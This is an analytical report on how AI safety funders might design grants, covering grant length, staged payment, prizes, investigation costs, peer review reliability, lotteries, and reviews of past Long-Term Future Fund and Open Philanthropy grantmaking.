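The science blog Nintil argues that the study can't separate the effect of the terms from Howard Hughes's skill at choosing scientists. Before their appointments, the investigators already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the prizewinners, and by the end of the study they had 2.65 times as many. The statistical model explained only about 16 percent of the variation in who got appointed. The selection panel also considered each candidate's plans in depth, so it may have recognised future stars whose records looked ordinary.

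Nintil compares this with picking fund managers. If two managers have equally good records, one may be skilled and the other lucky. The lucky one's results will probably get worse, so anyone who could tell them apart and picked the skilled one would seem to have improved that manager's performance.

The increase in failures is a partial answer, since there should have been fewer failures if the panel had only picked better scientists. But the panel may have picked scientists who were about to take more risks anyway, which Azoulay and colleagues concede they can't rule out.

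The 97 percent figure is also very uncertain. The study's simpler before-and-after comparison, which doesn't reweight the prizewinners, gives an increase of 44 percent. Even the preferred method's published standard error implies a range from roughly 23 to 215 percent. The true effect is probably positive, but a funder shouldn't expect to double its breakthroughs by copying these terms.

It would also be hard to know which term to copy, because Howard Hughes offered more time, money, freedom and expert feedback all at once. Per dollar, its investigators published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The study's comparison of three-year NIH grants with five-year Howard Hughes appointments is also out of date. According to Nintil, standard NIH grants now run for about five years and Howard Hughes appointments for seven.

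Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the programme could grow easily, because it accepts only exceptional scientists and its reviews take up a lot of other exceptional scientists' time. A funder that offered the same freedom to ten times as many people would have to accept weaker candidates or give worse feedback.

NIH's own programme for funding people, the Pioneer Award, raises a similar question about value for money. Experts rated the winners' work more highly than that of comparable scientists with ordinary grants. But Nintil reports that the same money, spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants, would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. The award could still be the better choice if only the best few papers matter. However, 80 percent of applicants who didn't win pursued their ideas at least partly anyway, which reduces how much of the winners' work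 can be credited to the award.

### How much do length, size and freedom matter?

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to separate the effects of a grant's length from those of its size. They offered 4,175 American professors a hypothetical grant of random size and length, and asked which two changes to their research the grant would most help them make. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured professors. Doubling the length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones.

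Longer grants also reduced the pressure to work quickly. Professors offered ten years of funding were about 9 percentage points less likely than those offered two years to choose working faster. Larger grants mostly encouraged professors to expand existing projects. Professors offered $2 million were about 8 points more likely to choose expansion than those offered $100,000.

Myers and Tham calculate that changing a grant's terms by a realistic 15 to 30 percent would alter the share of researchers choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The professors they surveyed cared much more about money than time, and would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant of roughly $780,000 by a year. Their answers about imaginary grants may differ from what they would do with real ones, and only about 3 percent of those invited completed the survey.

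*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study of real grants, by Veugelers and colleagues, that found a different pattern. Early-career winners of European Research Council grants became more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but the study found no evidence of this among senior winners. It compared getting a grant with not getting one, while the other study compared longer grants with shorter ones. A young scientist may need a first large grant to become independent, but another year of funding may do little to make them take more risks.

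A lenient grant may achieve little if the funder is strict about renewing it. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015 and measured risk in four ways, such as whether the work led to both big successes and failures, and whether the scientist had moved into a new subject. The riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the least risky tenth, depending on the measure. Among renewed grants, patents later cited the riskier ones more often, which suggests that reviewers were too strict, though they may have been right to drop some of the risky projects. The gap in renewal rates was larger for less experienced scientists and in newer areas of research, both of which are common in AI safety.

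Restrictions on spending can do similar damage. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to NIH with three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of the money into it anyway, and it worked. Four years later his reviewers wrote that they were "glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. Azoulay and colleagues cite this as an example of how much a scientist had to gamble under NIH's rules. We hear less about scientists who ignored good advice and wasted the money, but if NIH had made Capecchi follow its reviewers' advice, it would have prevented the discovery.

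Milestones make it harder to change direction in this way. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that competition for grants already favours research that applicants can credibly promise in advance. A milestone such as "publish a working method by June" strengthens this bias, because the safest method to promise is one that nearly works already. Milestones are better suited to work with predictable steps, such as hiring staff or building software. For exploratory research, a funder could ask the team to find out by June whether the idea works, so that a clear negative result also meets the milestone.

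### Paying in stages

A funder can also limit its losses as venture capitalists do, by paying for a small pilot before committing the rest of the money. Suppose a $3 million project has a 20 percent chance of being worth $12 million and is otherwise worth nothing. A funder that commits all the money at once loses $0.6 million on average (0.2 × 12 − 3).

Now suppose that the first $0.5 million pays for a pilot that reveals whether the project will work. The funder spends the other $2.5 million only if it will, and gains $1.4 million on average (0.2 × 9.5 − 0.5). If the pilot's results lead the funder to wrongly end half of the good projects, the gain falls to $0.45 million. Staging is still worthwhile, but only because the funder would otherwise reject the project. The last column of the table shows the results for a project with a 40 percent chance of success.

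| Policy | 20% chance of success | 40% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Commit the full $3 million | −$0.6M | $1.8M |
| Run a pilot that reveals the answer | $1.4M | $3.3M |
| Run a pilot that wrongly ends half of the good projects | $0.45M | $1.4M |

For the more promising project, using the unreliable pilot is worse than committing all the money at the start. The funder saves money on failures but loses more by ending good projects too soon. Staging is better for a project this promising only if the pilot leads the funder to end fewer than about 39 percent of good projects.

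The main danger of short grants in slow research is that funders will judge the work before it can show results. If the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had judged its programme after three years by counting papers, it would have seen almost no benefit. A funder who makes a one-year grant for a new theory of alignment will usually learn whether the researchers are working hard and thinking clearly, but not whether the theory is right. Ending the grant because there are no results yet is close to ending it at random.

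Researchers also change their plans when grants are staged. Suppose the team in the 20 percent example switches to a version of the project that would look good sooner but be worth only $6 million. The gain from a perfect pilot then falls from $1.4 million to $0.2 million. Nintil makes a similar objection to a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which recommends starting many projects and quickly ending the unpromising ones. This approach works if the projects already exist, but researchers who expect a quick decision may never propose projects that are slow to show promise.

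Paying a grant in stages works best when a cheap test can quickly produce a clear result. If a team wants to build a tool that detects deception in AI models, a few months of experiments on small models may show whether the idea has any promise. If there is no such test, the funder should either commit for long enough to learn something or not make the grant.

### Paying for results

Funders can avoid much of this guesswork by paying only after the work succeeds. They can offer a prize for solving a stated problem, or commit in advance to buy a product that meets a stated standard. They can also pay for past work that has turned out to be valuable, which is called retroactive funding.

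| Way of paying | What the funder has to know | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grant in advance | Which people or ideas are likely to succeed | The funder |
| Prize | Which problem matters and how to recognise a solution | The competitors |
| Advance commitment | What standard a useful product must meet and how much to pay for it | The developer, who also loses if nobody wants the product |
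| Retroactive funding | How valuable finished work has been | The researchers or whoever financed them |

Suppose each of five teams must spend $300,000 for an independent 20 percent chance of solving a problem. Funding all of them in advance costs $1.5 million. If they compete for one prize instead, each has about a 13 percent chance of winning it, so the prize must be at least $2.2 million for them to break even. The chance that some team wins is 67 percent, so the funder's expected cost is also $1.5 million. Teams that dislike risk would want a larger prize.

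A prize serves a funder better than a grant when the teams know more about their chances than the funder does. A team that knows it has a 2 percent chance of success might accept a grant but wouldn't enter a competition. But a team with an excellent idea and no savings can't enter either. Many AI safety researchers are in that position, so a funder may need to combine a prize with small grants to cover the cost of competing.

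How funders divide prize money may matter too. In a field experiment with a large life-sciences company, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020, *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance*) found that giving all the money to one winner led to more novel work than sharing the same total among the ten best entries.

An advance commitment could create a buyer, which AI safety lacks. For example, a funder could promise $50,000 for each of the first 20 safety tests that independent evaluators carry out with a new tool, if the tool meets an agreed standard. Developers would then have a reason to build something evaluators want to use. But the funder has to write the standard before anyone has built the tool, so a team could meet it with a tool that no longer works on the latest models.

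Retroactive funding needs the least foresight, so it appeals to funders who cannot tell which work will succeed. But the funder still has to work out how much good the research did, which can remain unclear for years. Researchers also have to believe that the money will come. If they think the funder has only a 50 percent chance of recognising a success, the payment has to be twice as large to give them the same incentive as a guaranteed one.

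Paying only for good results also rewards people for taking risks with other people's safety. Consider a project that costs $200,000 and is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $1 million of harm. On average, it does no good and uses up money. But if a retroactive funder pays $1 million for the good outcome and nothing for the bad one, the project's backers make an average profit of $300,000. A prize can create the same problem. Funders should use retroactive funding and prizes mainly for work that is unlikely to do serious harm, or refuse to pay for projects that succeeded but were reckless when they began.

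### Terms for AI safety organisations

The Howard Hughes results took longer to appear than some AI safety funders think they have. Longer grants might also make researchers less inclined to hurry. Many experiments on AI models take days or weeks, so AI safety teams can often learn that an idea is wrong much sooner than a biology laboratory can. Staging is therefore more useful for experimental AI safety work than the life-science evidence suggests, though it does little for theory.

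Short timelines are a better argument for flexible grants than for short ones. If a three-year grant ties a team to one agenda, both the funder and the team are stuck when new models make that agenda obsolete. A grant that supports the team itself lets the researchers change direction the same week without applying for approval. However, while a biologist who changes subjects usually wastes money at worst, an AI safety team might move into work that makes models more powerful. The funder can therefore list the kinds of potentially harmful work that the team must discuss with it first, and leave everything else to the team.

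Computing power is easier to fund in stages than salaries, because needs and prices change quickly and nobody loses a job when a rental contract ends. Suppose a team spends $1 million a year on salaries and $2 million on computing. Funding both for three years commits $9 million, while funding three years of salaries and one year of computing commits $5 million and still gives the staff most of the security of the full commitment.

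Funding security matters more to staff at AI safety nonprofits than it did to the Howard Hughes investigators, who also had university posts. The professors in Myers and Tham's survey may have put a low value on longer grants because they expected money from other sources. A nonprofit with one main funder can't count on that. Its staff can often earn much more at an AI company, and some will start looking for other jobs when their funding has six months left. If each member of a five-person team has a 20 percent chance of leaving while waiting for a renewal decision, the chance that all five stay is only 33 percent. A funder can reduce this risk at no extra cost by deciding on renewal a year before the grant ends.

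Failure is also less frightening when these researchers could earn a high salary elsewhere, so they may need less encouragement to take risks than a young biologist does. A longer grant may matter most to them as a reason to leave a company job. This would fit Myers and Tham's conclusion that a grant's terms affect who applies more than they affect how grantees work.

Notice of exit is probably the cheapest of these terms, because the funder pays only when it decides not to renew. If a funder makes three-year grants of $3 million, declines to renew 16 percent of them, and pays those teams for another six months at the same rate, the promise costs an average of $80,000 per grant, less than 3 percent of the budget. The notice gives staff time to find other work or another funder, and makes it easier for the grantmaker to stop funding a project that has clearly failed.

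## How much investigation is worth its cost?

Staged payments and notice of exit limit the cost of a bad grant after funding starts. A funder can also investigate more before it pays, but a grantmaker who spends a week on one proposal can't spend that week on another, and the applicant has to wait. The extra investigation is worthwhile only if it might change the funder's decision.

### The value of a perfect answer

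Suppose a $1 million grant will do $3 million of good if the project is sound and nothing if it isn't. The funder breaks even if the project has a one-in-three chance of being sound.

If the project has a 30 percent chance of being sound, a funder that knows nothing more should say no. If it could learn the truth first, it would fund the project in the 30 percent of cases where it is sound and gain $2 million each time, so perfect knowledge is worth $0.6 million on average. At 60 percent, a funder that knows nothing more should say yes. Perfect knowledge would save it $1 million in the 40 percent of cases where the project is unsound, which is worth $0.4 million on average. At 90 percent, perfect knowledge is worth only $0.1 million.

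If *p* is the chance that the project is sound, perfect knowledge is worth 2*p* million dollars when *p* is below the break-even point and 1 − *p* million when it is above. The value peaks at $0.67 million at the break-even point, where *p* is one in three, because the funder is most likely to make an expensive mistake there, either by funding an unsound project or by rejecting a sound one.

No real investigation gives a perfect answer. The table compares a strong check, which passes 90 percent of sound projects and 10 percent of unsound ones, with a weak check, which passes 70 percent of sound projects and 30 percent of unsound ones.

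| Chance that the project is sound | Perfect knowledge | Strong check | Weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.2M | $0.09M | $0 |
| 30% | $0.6M | $0.47M | $0.21M |
| 60% | $0.4M | $0.24M | $0 |
| 90% | $0.1M | $0 | $0 |

The zeros mark cases where a check gives the funder some information but not enough to change its decision. For example, a project with a 60 percent chance of being sound still has a 39 percent chance after failing the weak check. That is above the break-even point, so the funder should pay for the project either way. If it followed the check's result anyway, it would do $80,000 worse on average than if it had never checked.

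### Hours, delay and harm

The main cost of investigating a grant is the other grants the grantmaker could have made in that time. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, who expects a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 1,800 working hours, that is about $16,700 an hour. If each dollar granted produces $1.50 of value on average, an hour of grantmaking creates about $8,300 of net value, far more than any grantmaker's hourly pay.

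At that price, the strong check is worth up to 56 hours for the project with a 30 percent chance and up to 29 hours for the one with a 60 percent chance. For a $100,000 grant with a 30 percent chance and the same returns, the check is worth less than six hours. A $10 million grant justifies ten times as many hours as a $1 million one, but it rarely takes ten times as long to investigate. So large grants near the funding bar deserve most of the scrutiny.

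Delay reduces the value of a check most when the funder would have said yes anyway. Suppose the strong check takes three months, and a sound project loses a tenth of its value while it waits. The value of the check then falls from $0.47 million to $0.39 million for the 30 percent project, and from $0.24 million to $0.08 million for the 60 percent one. Catherine Brewer, a Coefficient grantmaker, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them.

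The possibility that a project will do harm is a much stronger reason to investigate than the possibility that it will do nothing. Suppose a $1 million project has a 60 percent chance of doing $3 million of good, a 30 percent chance of doing nothing and a 10 percent chance of doing $5 million of harm. Finding out only whether the project would be harmful would save the funder $0.6 million on average, compared with $0.3 million for finding out only whether it would be useless, although harm is a third as likely.

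The size of the grant matters much less when a project could do harm. If a funder is about to approve a $50,000 project that has a 2 percent chance of doing $5 million of harm, the funder could justify spending up to about $100,000, twice the grant, to find out whether it would do that harm.

Funders can reduce the work of an investigation by starting with the easiest question to answer that might end it. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for whatever would make him say no the fastest. Calling other funders who have seen the proposal is often a good start.

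### How well do reviewers predict results?

All of this depends on how accurate a check can be. The best evidence comes from the NIH, where committees of scientists give each application a percentile score, and 0 is the best score.

Two economists compared those scores with the results of 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, career stage and institution. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact papers and 14 percent fewer later patents. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* also reports these figures. The scores were best at predicting the biggest hits, which is encouraging for hits-based funders, but they did not help screen out papers that hardly anyone cited.

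Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Among these grants, scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Choosing the better-scored grant from a pair, one from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, would identify the more-cited grant about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17 percent produced no citations.

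The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, ten extra points were still associated with about 96 fewer citations, and half of the grants had fewer than 128 citations. A score can predict very little about one grant and still be useful to an agency that makes thousands. But some of the difference in citations may have nothing to do with the reviewers' skill. Fang and colleagues point out that papers receive more citations than they used to, while newer grants tend to have better scores because NIH has become more selective.

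Both analyses also cover only funded grants, so they cannot show what the rejected applicants would have achieved or whether reviewers are good at rejecting hopeless proposals. The one small exception is that NIH staff occasionally funded applications with scores worse than 50, and these did better than their scores predicted. Officials who sometimes overrule reviewers, like the programme directors at ARPA-E, may know something the reviewers don't.

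Reviewers also disagree with each other. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*) copied the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality. Even reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses did not give similar scores, although they all had the same instructions.

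Members of the same research team reported that discussion raised agreement within a panel from 0.08 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement between different panels stayed around zero. A panel that reaches consensus through discussion may therefore feel much surer than it should, since another panel could easily have reached a different conclusion.

But all 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually, and it is hard for reviewers to agree on how to rank good applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee measured this effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, was about 0.4 across the full set but often close to zero among the best applications. A later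 experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed a mix of funded and unfunded NIH applications, still found low agreement, so the narrow range of quality doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

More reviewers would help, but a funder would need between 6 and 15 per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, the usual standard for "good", according to calculations from earlier studies in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own data, which cover 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, average reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65. Only about 3 percent of the disagreement came from some reviewers consistently differing more from their colleagues. Most of it depended on the particular application or had no identifiable cause, and reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Replacing reviewers with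 better ones therefore probably wouldn't help much.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen out the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners from the rest. Advocates argue that reviewers are better at spotting bad proposals than at ranking good ones, so ranking the good ones wastes effort and gives reviewers' biases more influence. A draw also gives an unfashionable idea that passes the screen the same chance as a fashionable one. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could identify the top 20 percent of applications and fund some of them at random.

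*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether a poor application deserved funding 81 to 82 percent of the time, but agreed about the top-scoring ones only 33 to 35 percent of the time. Their scores differed more on the poor applications, but rarely by enough to make one look fundable.

Whether to rank the finalists depends on the size of the grants. Suppose 20 proposals pass the screen, half of them are sound, and the funder can afford ten. A lottery will pick five sound ones on average. Ranking them about as accurately as NIH scores do would raise that to about 5.3. With $1 million grants that each do $3 million of good when they succeed, the ranking is worth about $850,000. At ten hours per proposal, that is about $4,200 an hour, or half of what the busy grantmaker above could achieve elsewhere. The ranking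 would be well worth doing for $10 million grants, but for £10,000 grants it would be worth about £42 an hour.

The lotteries funders have tried are for small grants. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants of NZ$150,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Lottery for research grants backed by New Zealand academics* (2020). A panel decides which ideas are innovative and viable, and the council then draws winners from those until the money runs out.

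*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of funding applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63 percent favoured the lottery and 25 percent opposed it. But only 39 percent of those invited replied, and people who dislike lotteries may never have applied for the funding. The survey also did not measure whether the lottery funded better research.

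In 2022 the British Academy began a trial of awarding its Small Research Grants by lottery. These are grants of £10,000 for the humanities and social sciences. The programme had far more applicants than it could fund, and the academy wanted to reduce its assessors' workload and the scope for unconscious bias. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that, after four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities had applied and won. The academy's head also said that rejected applicants accepted the result more readily.

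These are real benefits, but the larger number of applicants may explain some of the new winners better than the draw itself does. More applicants also mean more proposals to screen, which offsets some of the time the lottery was meant to save. The trial hasn't yet shown how the research compares, and the British Academy has extended it to 2028 partly to find out, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025).

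A large advantage of a lottery is that it lets a funder measure what its grants change. Winners and losers have passed the same screen and differ only by luck, so the funder can compare what happens to each group. AI safety funders almost never get such a clean estimate of counterfactual impact. With a few dozen people in each group, they could learn whether grants keep researchers in the field, but not whether grants produce rare breakthroughs.

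### Would a lottery suit AI safety?

A lottery might fund something dangerous. Suppose one of 20 finalists would do 20 units of harm and each of the others would do 1 unit of good. If the funder draws ten at random, it can expect 9.5 units of good and 10 of harm, so it would do better to fund nothing. If it first runs a check that catches the harmful project 80 percent of the time and never rejects a harmless one, the expected net result rises from −0.5 to +7.9 units.

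The funder needs a separate check for harm whether it ranks the finalists by quality or draws lots, because a harmful project with a brilliant team would rank near the top. For many AI safety proposals, that check is the hard part, since evaluators disagree about which research directions are harmful. A lottery is safest for grants with little room for harm, such as travel, course fees or a few months' salary for someone learning the field.

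A draw is useful when a funder has more good proposals than money, as NIH and the British Academy do. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, mostly doesn't have that problem, because it is mainly short of staff time. A funder with enough money for every proposal that passes a quick screen can fund them all without a draw and save the hours it would have spent on ranking.

A funder could use a lottery to choose some of the proposals its grantmakers investigate. Suppose 200 unsolicited proposals look plausible and the staff can investigate 40. They will tend to start with applicants they recognise. If they filled even ten of the 40 places by lottery, they would examine some applicants they would otherwise have missed, and over time they could find out whether the applicants they recognised were better.

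### Too few grantmakers

A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. If these people direct about $1.6 billion in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $27 million to $53 million. He remembers plausible proposals that Coefficient rejected, or left in a queue for too long, because nobody had time to look at them properly.

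Most people who describe this shortage are trying to recruit grantmakers, so some scepticism is fair. One evaluator who sometimes works for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) replied to a Coefficient hiring notice by pointing out that SFF hires people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The evaluator asked why Coefficient can't do the same if this works, and why SFF exists if it doesn't.

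A Coefficient manager answered that an organisation may still need money because it wants other funders, its next project falls below Coefficient's bar, or it is waiting for Coefficient to review a renewal. He added that his team spends much of its time deciding which organisations should exist and finding people to start them, which takes far longer than judging applications. This is a reasonable answer for new organisations but less convincing for those waiting in the queue, since a short investigation by a temporary evaluator would probably be better than none.

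### Coefficient's case for speed

Coefficient has shortened its investigations so that each grantmaker can handle more grants and applicants wait less. It did this partly because it thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity work says he now expects it sooner than he used to because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and his own daily use of AI. He says he is uncertain, and thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer to arrive.

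Coefficient also expects a wave of new donors. It argues that organisations benefit more from money now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan before they can use the new donors' money well. But those donors may well start with the organisations that Coefficient has already built up, so if Coefficient hastily funds a weak organisation now, new donors could later give it much more. Careful investigation is therefore worth more than its effect on Coefficient's own budget would suggest.

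Coefficient approved the $10 million grant for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. The founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so his mathematical ability needed no investigation. It is much less certain that he can run an institute or that mathematicians will find useful problems there.

If the earlier figures apply and the institute had a 90 percent chance of being sound, even the strong check would have been worth nothing. At 60 percent, it would have been worth $2.4 million, or about $0.8 million if a three-month delay reduced the institute's value by a tenth. So the quick decision was right only if Coefficient was already quite confident, or if 12 days were enough for a strong check. It also helps that Coefficient calls this an initial grant, because it can learn more before it pays for the next stage.

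Speed is easiest to defend for grants like this one to a famous founder, where the main risk is that the project fails. It is harder to defend for a project that might make AI more capable or provoke a political backlash. A funder that wants to move fast could still ask in every investigation, however short, how the project might do serious harm.

### Do grantmakers need more experience?

Some critics think AI safety funders lack the professional skills to make quick decisions well. In 2025 the former head of a Washington advocacy group looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five major funders and found none who had made grants at a mainstream foundation. He argued that they rely on intuition and so favour research, which is familiar to them, over political advocacy. He wanted funders to hire experienced grantmakers, publish their criteria and score each application against each criterion.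 He had a strong interest in the question, since all five funders had turned his group down and it had to stop operating. But the rejection letters he published gave little idea of what the group could have done better.

He had spent five years running funding competitions for homelessness services, where evaluators could award points for the number of clients a programme housed or enrolled in health insurance. AI safety funders have few such results to count. He says himself that they can't learn much from outcomes, so skills from fields with good feedback probably won't transfer as well as he hopes.

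The NIH evidence suggests that formal scoring has limits. Pier and colleagues' reviewers had detailed instructions, a standard scale and scientific expertise, yet they still disagreed widely. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to bring only small improvements. Some grantmakers also worry that applicants would focus on earning points rather than on achieving results. For example, an advocacy group that earns points for meetings with Congress could hold many meetings that achieve nothing.

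Written criteria take little effort to write, and they would help even if they couldn't predict results. Applicants could see what a funder wants before they spend weeks on a proposal. A grantmaker who scores a friend's project highly on every criterion would have to give reasons that a colleague could question. Experienced advocates on the staff would also be better able to judge political projects, whose success depends on people most AI safety researchers have never met.

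### Haste and unfamiliar applicants

A busy funder has good reason to choose applicants it knows. Suppose a grantmaker needs five hours to run the strong check on someone from her own circle but 20 hours for a stranger. For a $1 million project with a 30 percent chance of being sound, the check is worth $94,000 an hour for the familiar applicant and $23,500 for the stranger. Both are well above the $8,300 an hour her time is worth elsewhere, so a funder with enough staff would check both. When hours are short, she checks the familiar applicants first and may never reach the strangers.

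Each of these choices is sensible, but together they can mislead the funder. It never finds out how good the strangers were, so its record seems to show that the best projects come from people it already knows. Coefficient has also closed an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give its staff time to look for founders themselves. That may well produce better organisations, but it removes one way for strangers to get noticed.

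Hiring will help only if the new grantmakers know different people from the current ones. A funder can add such people faster as regrantors, since it doesn't have to train them as full-time staff. It could also reserve a tenth of its investigation time for applicants whom nobody on the staff has met. For a grantmaker who works 1,800 hours a year, that is enough to investigate nine of them for 20 hours each.

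## How well have AI safety funders chosen so far?

A funder can't tell whether it chose well by looking only at how the projects it paid for turned out. Suppose 100 researchers get grants and 60 of them produce useful work. If 40 of those 60 would have done so without the money, the grants account for only 20 of the successes. Suppose the funder also turned down 100 researchers who found money elsewhere, and 55 of them produced useful work. By that comparison, the funder gained only about five successes by choosing the people it funded over the people it rejected.

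In this example, the money did a lot of good, but the choice between applicants hardly mattered. Showing that a funder chose well therefore requires evidence of results, counterfactual impact and how the funded projects compare with those it turned down. AI safety funders have published a fair amount about their results, a little about counterfactual impact and very little about what happened to the applicants they rejected.

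### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews what became of the grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. It covers 23 grants worth $803,650. Sempere left out five more, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He briefly searched Google and two online forums for each grantee to judge whether the grant had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable.

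| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent) did at least as well as expected. They account for about 40 percent of the money, although Sempere describes the success rate as 30 to 40 percent. If the six grantees he couldn't assess all succeeded, the share of successful grants would be 74 percent. He first took their silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to locate.

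Sempere published two of his assessments. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views per video grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, though he couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000. Its organiser said the money had kept it open until 2020, and Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. He kept his other assessments private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks, so outsiders can't check those ratings.

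The success rate also doesn't show whether the fund took the right amount of risk, because the categories don't measure the size of a success. The table would look the same even if one grant had done nearly all the good. Sempere found the rate disappointing at first, then thought it might be about right for hits-based giving. One reader thought it was so high that the fund must have been too cautious.

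Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. A funder that relied on this would make fewer bad grants, but it would also favour people who can afford to work unpaid until they have results to show.

### A video game that never appeared

In July 2022 the fund gave a small company $100,000 to make and market a game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years later, a critic went through the fund's public database and found no sign of the game. The fund manager who led the evaluation agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He added that most early-stage ventures fail and money had been unusually plentiful at the time. Another manager believed the developer had worked the promised hours.

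The critic claimed to have found many other cases, some of them worse, but described only this one in detail. A single failure chosen by a critic is no better evidence about a fund than a success chosen by the fund itself. Still, the project failed at its first step, which was to produce a game. A funder can reasonably accept a high risk that a game won't change anyone's mind, but a developer with $100,000 should usually be able to make one.

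A finished game would have been hard to judge too. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, attracted 450,000 players in 11 days, but two participants in the discussion of the grant disagreed about the game's counterfactual impact. One knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety research because of it. The other knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through it, and guessed that this was worth more than $100,000.

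In the same discussion, a manager said the fund had commissioned some work on how its past grants turned out, but had been unhappy with that work. He hoped to find a better way to evaluate them.

### Evaluating the process instead of the results

Giving What We Can promotes effective giving and independently assesses the organisations that advise donors. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), it recommended the Long-Term Future Fund as a top-rated fund. Townsend's *Evaluation report* (2023) compared the fund with Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and found no clear reason to give the next dollar to one rather than the other. Giving What We Can therefore planned to split its own catastrophic-risk money equally between them.

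The evaluators had an average of about ten researcher-days for each organisation, including planning and discussion. At Longview, they mainly examined how staff made decisions, such as whether staff consulted experts, coordinated with other funders and had a clear theory of impact. The evaluators saw only one proposal that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded. Giving What We Can had also started the Emerging Challenges Fund, a conflict of interest that Townsend discloses.

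An evaluation of this kind can catch careless grantmaking, but careful grantmakers can still choose badly, and nobody can tell from their templates whether they did. In late 2025, Giving What We Can listed the Long-Term Future Fund among its next priorities for re-evaluation (*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, 2025). The fund closed the following August. The 23 grants Sempere reviewed, in the most systematic outside check, make up less than 3 percent of the more than 820 the fund eventually made.

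### What grantmakers can forecast

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tested its staff more rigorously. Its grant investigators can add forecasts with probabilities to the case for a grant, and *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the results. By March 2022, investigators had made 2,850 forecasts across the organisation's causes, not only AI. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had scored 743 as true or false.

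The forecasters were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time. The clearest exception was forecasts above 90 percent, which came true slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight of them. A later check by Open Philanthropy found signs of mild overconfidence overall. Events forecast to be 10 percentage points more likely happened about 8 to 10 points more often.

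Calibration alone isn't enough to judge the forecasts. About half of the events happened, so someone who said "50 percent" every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated. Prieto therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). Always saying 50 percent would score 0.25, and the staff averaged 0.217.

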